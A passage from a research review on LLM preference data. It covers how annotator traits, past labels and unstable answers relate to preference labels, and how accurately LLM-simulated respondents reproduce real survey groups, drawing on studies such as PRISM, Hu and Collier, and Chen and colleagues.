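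Researchers need the sensitive information only to study links that involve traits, and they could do that without a public release. A developer could keep the profiles private and publish the correlations, or let outside researchers run analyses on data that they can't copy.

The other defence of current practice, that most tasks have little disagreement worth recording, is partly right. When people ask for a capital city or a working piece of code, a pooled label is usually good enough, and personalising can do harm. Dong and colleagues found that training reward models on the individual tastes in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM lowered their scores on tests of safety and reasoning. Training on TL;DR, where there was little to personalise, hardly changed those scores.

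Some evidence also suggests that people differ little by group. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged which of two actions was preferable in a range of scenarios, with ten people per scenario. Every demographic group chose actions that expressed a given trait at about the same rate. This is evidence against using demographics to personalise such judgments, but it doesn't show that individuals agree.

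The datasets with the highest agreement are poor evidence for this defence, because their makers often removed disagreement or never recorded it. HelpSteer3's discarded scores would be more informative. Its makers already have several people's judgments of the same pairs, including those they dropped as too subjective. Releasing these judgments with random annotator IDs would show how often people disagree on everyday requests, and asking some of the annotators to judge the same pairs again would show how much of that disagreement lasts.

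## Studies of how personal traits relate to preferences

The gaps in these datasets matter most if the missing information would help predict people's choices. Only a few studies have measured how traits relate to preferences over models' responses. Many more have looked at other judgments, such as how offensive a comment is, and they generally find that traits predict little.

### Which models different people prefer

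Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants through a crowdwork site. The British and American samples roughly match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they live.

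The researchers sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. About 11% of these links were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Still, people from different backgrounds often asked the same things. Among clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People also disagreed about the answers to these shared questions, so differences in topic can't explain all the differences in preference.

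To compare groups' tastes, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, then recalculated the ranking for each group. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among US participants, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These are each model's largest moves in any group, so they partly reflect chance. The order of the top ten models was very uncertain even in random samples of 100 participants.

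*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares three traits and finds that model rankings vary most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both regions studied.

Changes in rank can make small differences look large. Suppose adjacent models in a ranking have win rates one percentage point apart, and one model wins 53% of comparisons among older people and 47% among an equally large group of younger people. That model will rank about three places higher among older people than it does overall, and about three places lower among younger people, but age will explain less than half a percent of the variance in individual choices.

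PRISM also shows how much people disagree overall. When the most popular model in the US sample was one of four options, it won 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. This disagreement could be mostly between people in the same group, or within one person. Group differences still matter for deciding whom to ask. When Kirk and colleagues chose a single model for everyone using only men's ratings, it tended to suit other people less well.

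### Personality types and 32 students

Demographics may be the wrong traits to measure. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied personality instead. They used the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire that groups the Myers-Briggs personality types into four temperaments, and selected eight university students of each temperament: Rationals (analytical problem-solvers), Idealists (imaginative and driven by values), Guardians (responsible organisers) and Artisans (adaptable and action-oriented). Half of each group worked with GPT-4 and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which model they had. Every student used their assigned model to answer questions about a spreadsheet of loans, write two poems, improve an email and identify a lost city from clues. After each task, they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

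Overall, GPT-4 and Claude received almost identical average ratings, 3.87 and 3.85. But Rationals rated GPT-4 higher (4.3 against 3.7), while Idealists rated Claude higher (4.4 against 3.6). These gaps are 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Guardians rated GPT-4 higher on the spreadsheet task (3.5 against 1.75) and Claude higher on the lost city task (4.25 against 3.25). Artisans rated the two models similarly.

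Each student in this study used only one model, so none of them chose between the models. The result for Idealists compares four people who used GPT-4 with four others who used Claude. With groups this small, the usual approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 1.44 at about −0.1 to 3.0, so even the largest result is compatible with no difference. The ratings also depended on whether the model got the answer right. On the spreadsheet task, students who wrote short prompts were more likely to get correct answers than students who pasted in large parts of the data. One or two failed attempts could lower a four-person group's average, whatever the students' temperament.

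The typology is another weakness. Personality varies along continuous scales, so people near a boundary can change type by answering a few questions differently. Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge that the sorter may be less precise than the Big Five, which scores people on five continuous dimensions, but they chose it because equal-sized groups are hard to form from continuous scores. A study doesn't need groups, however, because a regression can use the scores directly. Sorting people into types discards information, which is a bigger problem with only 32 participants. A more convincing study would have many more participants and have each person use both models.

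### Offensiveness, politeness and other judgments

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which several people rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, rather than stating preferences over a model's responses. They used a regression to split the variance in ratings into parts explained by the rater's recorded traits, by the text, and by neither. Traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. In a US election survey, by contrast, traits explained 72% of the variance in 2012 presidential votes.

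| Judgment | Traits recorded | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 11% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Toxicity, largest dataset | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
| 2012 presidential vote | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 72% | 72% |

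The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out the variance between texts, because some posts are more toxic than others whoever reads them. This makes it the better guide to how much traits could help with personalisation. If a yes-or-no choice splits a population evenly, and a trait that divides it into two equal groups explains 2.5% of the variance, a predictor using that trait is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 69% if the trait explains 14% of the variance, and to 92% if it explains 72%.

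The regression could miss some of what traits explain, because it only detects traits that make people rate texts higher or lower in general. If older people find swearing ruder than younger people do, but find formal emails more polite, the two effects can cancel out. The unexplained variance is also hard to interpret. Hu and Collier suggest that it includes personality, complex moral beliefs and lived experience, which the datasets didn't record, but it may also include wavering, the third part of the earlier three-way split.

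### Demographics against a person's own past labels

A neural network can learn that a trait matters for some texts and not for others. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings, using the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model. They combined five datasets with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans. Four contain ratings of the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of human-written texts. The fifth contains ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, which are closer to preferences over model responses but still aren't choices between two answers.

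One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. The researchers first tested the models on new texts rated by annotators from the training data. Demographics helped a little, ID numbers helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no further difference. Since an ID number doesn't describe the annotator, the model must have learned from that person's past ratings. The ID helped most on texts that people disagreed about.

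The second test used only annotators who were not in the model's training data. Adding their demographics to the text barely improved the model's predictions. If the model had learned how women or older people tend to rate texts, that should have helped it predict new people's ratings too.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contradiction by showing that demographics had worked as a substitute for the annotator ID. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her demographic profile identifies her as well as an ID would. The largest gains came from annotators with unique profiles like this, while demographics brought no consistent gain for people who shared a profile with many others.

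Demographic patterns might still appear with more people or better models. The safety data had only 104 annotators, which is probably too few to learn how combinations of four traits relate to ratings. But the sentiment data had 1,481, and demographics didn't help there either. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse, so the result may depend on the dataset and the model's design.

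How well a model matches a person also seems to depend on that person's own habits. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) used about 220,000 labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech to test what predicts whether a language model gives the same label as a particular person. Gender and ethnicity predicted very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 on a scale where 0 means no explanatory power. The figure rose to 0.213 after adding how difficult the text was, how readily the person took offence, and how closely the person agreed with others in the same group. This comparison favours the added measures, because the researchers calculated them from the same labels they were trying to match. Still, the models agreed more with White annotators than with Black annotators in all five datasets.

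*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) measured how language models' labels changed when a prompt mentioned gender, race or age, compared with irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign or house number. It reports notable influences of all three traits. The study used politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset in which Hu and Collier found that traits explained only 1.4% and 2.9% of the variance in people's ratings. The two results don't conflict, since a model can respond noticeably to a trait that makes little difference among people.

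### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many preference labels don't reflect a real preference. When there is no preference, neither traits nor past choices can predict it. They start from work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, which survey researchers call giving a non-attitude.

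A label can also reflect a constructed preference, formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so rewording the question changes the answer. Or it can be a measurement artefact, such as a high score from someone who misread the task. Genuine preferences tend to hold over time and across wordings, fit the person's related views and predict their behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues expect labels to be reliable when one response is clearly better, and less reliable on contested values, where developers most want human guidance.

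Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same answer from the same model more than once, although the study wasn't designed to repeat questions. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of these repeated ratings that were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

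These cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's broader figures don't establish this either. In the main analysis, participants gave clearly different scores in 136 of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts (20%). But in about half of those 136 pairs the responses differed, so some people may have liked one answer better. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for some 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold. This larger set probably includes different models' answers to a single prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

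The evidence on wording is cleaner and comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This evidence rests on only three pairs, though, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

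Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency doesn't average out. In PluriHarms, annotators whose ratings varied more within a theme, such as self-harm, rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering them out changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But this measure compares ratings of different prompts, so greater variation may reflect more careful judgment. For example, an annotator might rate a question about avoiding self-harm as harmless and a request for instructions as dangerous.

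Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the explanation for many of these results. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent. A developer therefore can't screen out unreliable annotators by their background and has to test their answers directly.

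### Testing whether a preference is stable

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests: asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the items, and checking whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Repeating or rewording a question won't reveal that people understand it differently. One annotator may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Detecting such differences requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups answer each question.

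The cheapest version of their plan repeats 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and adds 5% to 10% to the cost. A fuller version adds reworded questions, for 15% to 25% more. For important datasets, they recommend asking the same people 20% to 30% of the questions again after a week or two, interviewing annotators, and comparing groups. Together, these steps add at least 50% to the cost.

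Repeating only about 5 to 8 percent of items suits annotators who label many items. Ghafouri and colleagues want 15 to 20 repeated items per person, so each person would have to label roughly 190 to 400 items, far more than PRISM's median of 19 comparisons.

We can learn little about one person from even 20 repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses response A 75% of the time has a weak but real preference. That person would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time, and over 20 repeats the observed rate could range from about 41% to 84% by chance. Guessing would give 50%, so a rule that excluded people who seem to be guessing would also exclude some with weak preferences. Repeats are more useful for estimating how much people waver across a whole dataset.

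If human labels are partly unstable, matching them is an uncertain standard for synthetic data. Developers usually validate an LLM judge by counting how often it agrees with people, but agreement with an arbitrary answer has no value, and disagreement isn't always a fault. A judge that matches 70% of someone's choices is doing badly if the person repeats 95% of them when asked again. If the person repeats only 70%, the judge predicts the original choices as well as asking the person again would.

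A consistent judge can still be wrong about what users want, so consistency alone doesn't make synthetic labels a better standard. Human answers that stay the same when researchers repeat and reword the question are still the best available evidence of what people want. Where people's answers change, a developer has little reason to personalise, and a synthetic label may be no worse than a human one.

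### Which traits are worth collecting

The most useful traits to record are probably views that bear directly on the choice. Political views, for example, may predict how someone wants a model to discuss abortion but not how long they want a recipe to be. Hu and Collier recommend collecting data on attitudes, beliefs and behaviour as well as demographics, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on labelling sexism in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. But in two of Hu and Collier's datasets that included attitudes, traits still explained less than 5% of the variance.

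PRISM's survey suggests which questions help distinguish one person from another. Almost all participants wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, so these questions hardly separate them. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. However, the priorities participants stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, so a developer should check stated preferences against actual choices.

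Demographics are more useful for checking whom a dataset leaves out than for predicting what one person will choose. Broad categories are enough for that check, and using them reduces the privacy risk. Age is the best candidate for further study because it affects model rankings. The evidence on personality is still too limited to justify giving every annotator a long personality questionnaire.

A person's past choices are a better guide to their preferences when they have already made many similar ones. In most of Orlikowski and colleagues' datasets, each annotator rated 40 to 50 texts, and in the safety data, about 350. At $1.30 each, 50 comparisons would cost $65 per person. A new user has no past choices, and an existing user's may not carry over to an unfamiliar subject, so asking a few questions about relevant views is a sensible way to start. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotator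 IDs with demographics only on ratings of texts and conversations, so the comparison still needs to be repeated on choices between model responses. Community Alignment has the data to do this.

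## Simulated groups compared with real ones

Demographic traits explain little of how people judge text, yet researchers usually define simulated respondents by them. A prompt might describe a conservative woman of 45 with a college degree and ask the model to answer a survey question as she would. Researchers can check the simulated answers against those of real people who fit the same descriptions. Simulated groups differ from one another too much in some comparisons and too little in others. In one comparison, simulated choices were spread more evenly across the options than real ones.

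### Groups that differ too much

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, took their questions from two large surveys. Ten came from the long-running US General Social Survey (GSS), on subjects such as happiness, trust, gender roles and gun permits. Another 16 came from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and income equality in 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled about 100 real respondents and gave the model each person's demographics, including political views and party for the Americans.

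Political views explained about 10% of the variance in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variance in the simulated answers. The contrast was greater for confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the real variance and up to 67% of the simulated variance. Anyone relying on the simulation would have concluded that trust in banks was a partisan issue. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

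These are extreme cases. Across all questions and traits, the median excess was about 3 to 10 percentage points on the GSS, depending on the model and prompt, and 3 to 14 on the World Values Survey, excluding one model whose output was mostly unusable.

Companies often use simulated respondents to decide which group to target, so Chen and colleagues also compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups on each question. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real gap. Sonnet's highest group was also the wrong one in 50% of GSS cases and 72% of World Values Survey cases. On one question about government responsibility, real people with different levels of education were less than 5 points apart, but the simulated ones were 74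 points apart.

Small samples probably account for some of this. The real shares come from thousands of people, but the simulated ones come from about 100 respondents per question, or about 14 in each of the seven political categories. Each respondent answered twice, giving at most 28 answers per category. If a simulator gave every category the same 20% chance of choosing an answer, the highest and lowest categories would still typically be 20 to 30 points apart by luck, and politics would seem to explain 3% to 6% of the variance. The paper's confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they come from resampling the same small groups. The median excess could therefore be largely noise, and so could many of the wrong top groups, especially where the real groups are nearly tied, but noise can't explain a figure of 67%.

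### One answer or a set of probabilities

Chen and colleagues used two prompts, one asking for a single answer and the other for a probability for every option. The probabilities matched the overall distribution of real answers much more closely. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, they were 0.011 to 0.023 away from the real GSS distribution, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. On the World Values Survey, probabilities from the three models that could mostly follow the format were 0.037 to 0.046 away, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers.

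Single answers do worse because a model asked the same question about the same profile nearly always gives the same answer. Repeating a GSS prompt changed only 1% to 3% of the Claude models' answers. If a model always gives each group's most common answer, it can exaggerate or hide differences between groups. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives agree with a statement. The model would have all liberals agree and all conservatives disagree, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. But if 90% of liberals and 60% of conservatives agree, the model would have everyone agree, and the real 30-point gap would disappear.

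The habit of giving each group's most common answer can't explain the result on banks. Trust in banks differs so little between political categories that most of them probably share the same most common answer, so a model that gave those answers would show hardly any gap. The models must also have linked politics to trust in banks much more closely than people do.

Asking for probabilities doesn't remove that error. Sonnet's median excess on the GSS was about 10 points with probabilities and 8 with single answers, so a prompt that gives accurate results for the population can still give inaccurate ones for its groups. The larger models were no better at this than the smaller ones. Small models also had trouble following the format, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama returned unusable output 85% of the time on the World Values Survey. Reversing the order of the options, which should make no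 difference, changed about 10% of the Claude models' single answers on the GSS, and 14% to 23% in a smaller check on the World Values Survey.

### Groups that differ too little

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite error. They had eleven open-weight models answer two surveys, giving each model 15 demographic details about a real respondent and eight of that person's earlier answers. They recorded the probability each model gave to every option instead of taking a single answer. One survey, from the Pew Research Center, covered economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents and 63 questions. The other covered national identity and citizenship, with 1,513 respondents and 27 questions.

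The simulated groups resembled each other more than the real ones did. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin, and larger models made them too.

The models might still have inferred the remaining group differences from what each person had said. To check, Wang and colleagues shuffled the profiles, so that each person's earlier answers appeared beside a random stranger's demographics. They then grouped the simulated answers once by the real traits of the person who had given the earlier answers, and once by the traits in the shuffled profile. Grouping by profile showed more group differences, so the models relied more on the demographic label than on what the individual had said. Companies often validate simulated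 panels by checking that they reproduce known group differences, but a panel can therefore pass this check without representing the people in those groups well. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the models reacted to every demographic detail the researchers swapped, even when the human data showed no matching effect.

Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues disagree partly because they counted different gaps. Wang and colleagues analysed only pairs of groups that differed by at least 5 percentage points in the human data. This excludes invented gaps, such as the 74-point split over government responsibility. It also favours pairs whose gap in the human data is large partly by chance, which makes the models seem to understate group differences slightly more than they do. Chen and colleagues compared the highest and lowest of several small simulated groups,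 which tends to exaggerate the simulated gaps.

Including people's earlier answers in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent a model from exaggerating differences between groups. The Pew Research Center gave a model its panelists' demographic profiles and earlier answers and had it complete new questionnaires as those people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that these simulated respondents tended to exaggerate group differences and made some answers look nearly universal. This casts doubt on the idea that the earlier answers in the prompt also explain why Wang and colleagues found flatter groups.

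*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys covering seven topics, from health and crime to politics and technology. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group differently on the same question. Overall, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

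Ratto's results also complicate the contrast between circumstances and attitudes, because on some questions the models erased real differences in access to services and other lived experience, which are circumstances too. A model may do better on savings and debts because it can often infer them from a profile or an earlier answer. Such details are less useful for guessing whether someone can get a doctor's appointment.

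### Too few different answers

Argyle and colleagues (2023) reported that language models prompted with demographics could reproduce broad patterns in US political surveys, an approach that became known as silicon sampling. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the traits of real respondents to US election surveys and had it rate, as each respondent, how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. As *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) summarises their results, answers varied much less among simulated people with the same profile than among real ones. In regressions relating traits to answers, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between simulated and real data, and 32% of those, or about 15% of the total, had the opposite sign. The model is now several generations old, but later studies have found similar errors.

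A more recent comparison, *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published by the user-research firm Nielsen Norman Group in October 2026, reused an open question that 604 technology and design professionals had already answered. Respondents read a description of someone who studies people's needs and recommends how to improve a product, then said in their own words which field this work belongs to. The firm then used a commercial platform called Synthetic Users to create 120 simulated professionals and ask them the same question.

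Among the simulated professionals, 84% used a term related to UX (user experience), compared with about 70% of the real ones. Both surveys supported the conclusion that no other name has displaced UX. But the simulated answers contained far fewer distinct terms and differed less between job roles. If most people in every role say "UX", a model that favours the most common answer will produce both effects. For the choice between a UX term and any other, the variance is 0.21 (0.70 × 0.30) in the real survey and 0.13 (0.84 × 0.16) in the simulated one.

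Differences in sample size and method complicate the comparison. A sample of 120 is likely to contain fewer rare answers than a sample of 604, so some loss of variety would be expected even with real people. The platform also ran the survey as an interview and sometimes changed the wording of the question. Still, HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, from a Stanford project, describes the same pattern in longer texts, where real people's responses covered a much wider range than synthetic ones.

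### Choices that spread too evenly

Simulated answers don't always have too little variety. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 studies that organisations had run on UXtweak, a platform for testing designs. In 78 tasks, 2,073 people chose between designs such as web pages, app layouts and illustrations. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same images and a single persona summarising the whole audience, and had it produce choices for 20 participants at a time.

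The simulated and real distributions differed significantly in 44% of the tasks, and the most popular design was the same in 53%. If a task has two designs, guessing would pick the favourite half the time. The lack of a significant difference in the other 56% of tasks doesn't show that the simulation was right, since the studies averaged only about 71 participants. With 71 real and 71 simulated participants, if 50% of one group and 70% of the other chose a design, a statistical test would miss the difference almost a third of the time.

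The researchers measured variety by normalised entropy, which is 1 when every option is equally popular and 0 when everyone chooses the same one. It averaged 0.93 for the simulated choices and 0.86 for the real ones. With two options, 0.93 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, and 0.86 to about 72 to 28. Real people tended to have clearer favourites, although in a few tasks the real participants were divided and every simulated participant chose the same design.

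Generating 20 participants' choices at once may lead a model to vary them. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by having a model write four in a single pass. But when Kuric and colleagues gave each simulated participant a separate persona, the results changed little. Lowering the randomness of the output and removing the descriptive details didn't help much either. With the newer GPT 5.2, the simulated and real groups had the same favourite in 65% of tasks and different distributions of choices in 38%, but neither improvement was statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't tell which design people would like, so they spread the choices too evenly.

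### Turning written answers into ratings

Market research provides the most favourable result. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys of proposed personal care products. The surveys had 9,300 responses from Americans, who rated how likely they were to buy a product from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were given the same product concepts and answered as people with given demographics.

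When the researchers asked for a number, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most real people answered 4 or 5. So they asked instead for a short written statement about buying the product and converted it into a rating. A separate model turned the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared this with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and gave each rating a probability proportional to the similarity. They repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results. For GPT-4o, the similarity between the simulated and real distributions rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means they are identical.

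The study's best-known figure, 90%, measures how well the simulated shoppers ranked the products, not how many shoppers were given the right rating. For each product, the researchers calculated the average rating from real people and from simulated ones, then correlated the two sets of averages. Even a second human panel wouldn't match the first perfectly, because the real averages were all close to 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. To estimate the highest correlation one could expect, the researchers split the human respondents in half at random 2,000 times and correlated the halves. GPT-4o reached 90% of that maximum. If the halves correlated at 0.7, for example, the simulated and real averages would correlate at 0.63.

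A good distribution doesn't guarantee a good ranking. When the researchers left demographics out of Gemini's prompt, the distribution became even more realistic, with a similarity of 0.91 and the correct mean and standard deviation. But the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%, because the model now rated most products highly and the differences between products were much less informative. Direct numerical ratings scored about 80% on ranking, but their distribution was badly wrong.

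The method can also produce varied ratings when the simulated people don't differ. It converts each statement into probabilities over the five ratings, so a hundred simulated shoppers who all wrote the same sentence would still appear to give a range of ratings. In the earlier three-part split, that range would count as one person's wavering, not variance between people. The simulated shoppers did reproduce some real patterns by age and income, but they reproduced patterns by gender and region less well. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* notes that Maier and colleagues themselves advise caution about subgroup results.

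The ranking result is still impressive because GPT-4o was not trained on the surveys. A conventional statistical model trained on half of them reached only 65% of the ceiling on the other half, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the new product concepts as input, while the statistical model had only broad features of the products and respondents. Chen and colleagues used a harder test because their statistical models were trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

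### Whom demographic prompts help and hurt

An average error can hide the fact that a prompt improves predictions for some groups and worsens them for others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models as judges of how offensive, intimate or polite a text is. They used 43,402 human ratings by 971 people, from a collection that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled. For each text, they compared the model's probabilities on a five-point scale with the ratings from one demographic group, first without a profile in the prompt and then with that group's profile.

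Without a profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved the ratings of instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, so the overall effect was small. This imbalance was greatest for offensiveness, and profiles combining two traits made it worse. Versions of the same models without instruction tuning didn't show it, so the tuning is one possible cause.

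Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment mocking politicians who legislate on women's bodies. The two groups had the same average rating, but the men chose similar ratings while the women disagreed widely. A 70-billion-parameter Llama put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" when given a woman's profile, and 12% when given a man's. Its predictions showed a difference between the group averages that the real ratings did not, and they did not reproduce the disagreement among the women. Eight people are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but the example shows that a profile can change a model judge's rating without making it representative.

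Other studies also find that accuracy differs between groups. Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The Pew report's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), says the simulated surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are a large share of the US population, so small group size can't be the only reason for the differences in accuracy.

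Hu and Collier found that people's traits explain little of the variation in their ratings of politeness and offensiveness. Even a model that used profiles perfectly would therefore gain little from them on these tasks. If a model's ratings change a lot with the profile, the changes are more likely to add errors than to remove them.

### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once each result is matched to the part of the variance it measures.

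| Study | Topic | Form of the simulated answer | What the researchers compared | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Social attitudes and values | One option, or probabilities | Variance between groups | Groups too far apart |
| Wang and colleagues | Inequality and national identity | Probabilities, after eight earlier answers | Gaps between groups known to differ | Groups too close |
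| Ratto | Seven survey topics | Answers from personas | Each group's answers | Either, depending on topic |
| Nielsen Norman Group | Name of a profession | Open text | Variety of answers | Too little variety |
| Kuric and colleagues | Visual designs | Choices for a whole audience | Spread over the options | Too much variety |
| Maier and colleagues | Buying products | Text converted into ratings | Product averages and distribution of ratings | Product averages too far apart |
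| Occhipinti and colleagues | Ratings of texts | Probabilities | Each group's ratings | Worse for minority groups |

Kuric and colleagues, for example, measured the total spread, which doesn't show whether the designs' supporters belonged to different groups. The same result could occur whether group differences were exaggerated or flattened.

A simulator can also exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the variety within them. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another agree with a statement, but a simulator puts these shares at 98% and 60%. The gap has almost doubled, from 20 points to 38, while the variance within the groups has fallen by more than 40%. Pew Research Center similarly describes the wider research as finding that AI estimates both stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

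The conflict between Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues is more real, because both measured differences between groups. Their studies differed in how gaps were selected, the size of the simulated samples, the topics and the form of the answers, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Running Wang and colleagues' questions with single answers, and Chen and colleagues' questions with real and simulated samples of equal size, would show how much answer form and sample size each contribute to the conflict.

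Familiar topics may be easier to simulate as well. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the company's best simulation could recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and on comparisons between groups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the differences between topics that Ratto reports are consistent with it.

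### From survey answers to preferences between responses

Preference labels could be easier or harder to simulate than survey answers. A label records which text someone would choose to receive, not what they think about an issue, so a conservative who opposes a policy may still prefer a balanced explanation of it to one that agrees with them. A model that infers taste from political views could therefore exaggerate group differences even more than it does in surveys. On the other hand, many requests to assistants have nothing to do with politics or identity, so the gaps that Chen and colleagues found are weak evidence of how people prefer, for example, recipes to be written.

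Models may also have seen the results of public surveys such as the GSS during training, which would help them reproduce the overall distribution. No published results exist for a population's preferences between newly generated responses, so the close match from probability prompts may not extend to them.

The result from Maier and colleagues applies best to predicting average quality. Their task of ranking new product concepts by average appeal resembles scoring responses by how much people would like them overall. The result supports using simulated people for a shared reward model, although the test covered 57 concepts for one kind of product. It gives little support for using them for personalisation, because the main score would stay the same if the simulator assigned the right ratings to the wrong people.

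Kuric and colleagues' tasks have the same form as preference data, since people choose between options they can see. The low agreement on favourites suggests that models may judge appeal poorly, but the options were images, and models may be better at judging text. Nielsen Norman Group's question is more relevant to synthetic prompts and responses than to labels. If simulated users mostly name the same profession, they may also write similar requests, and no labelling method can recover tastes that the resulting responses don't reveal. Drawing the personas from a census doesn't solve this. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even an exact demographic mix gives biased results if the answers within each group are wrong.

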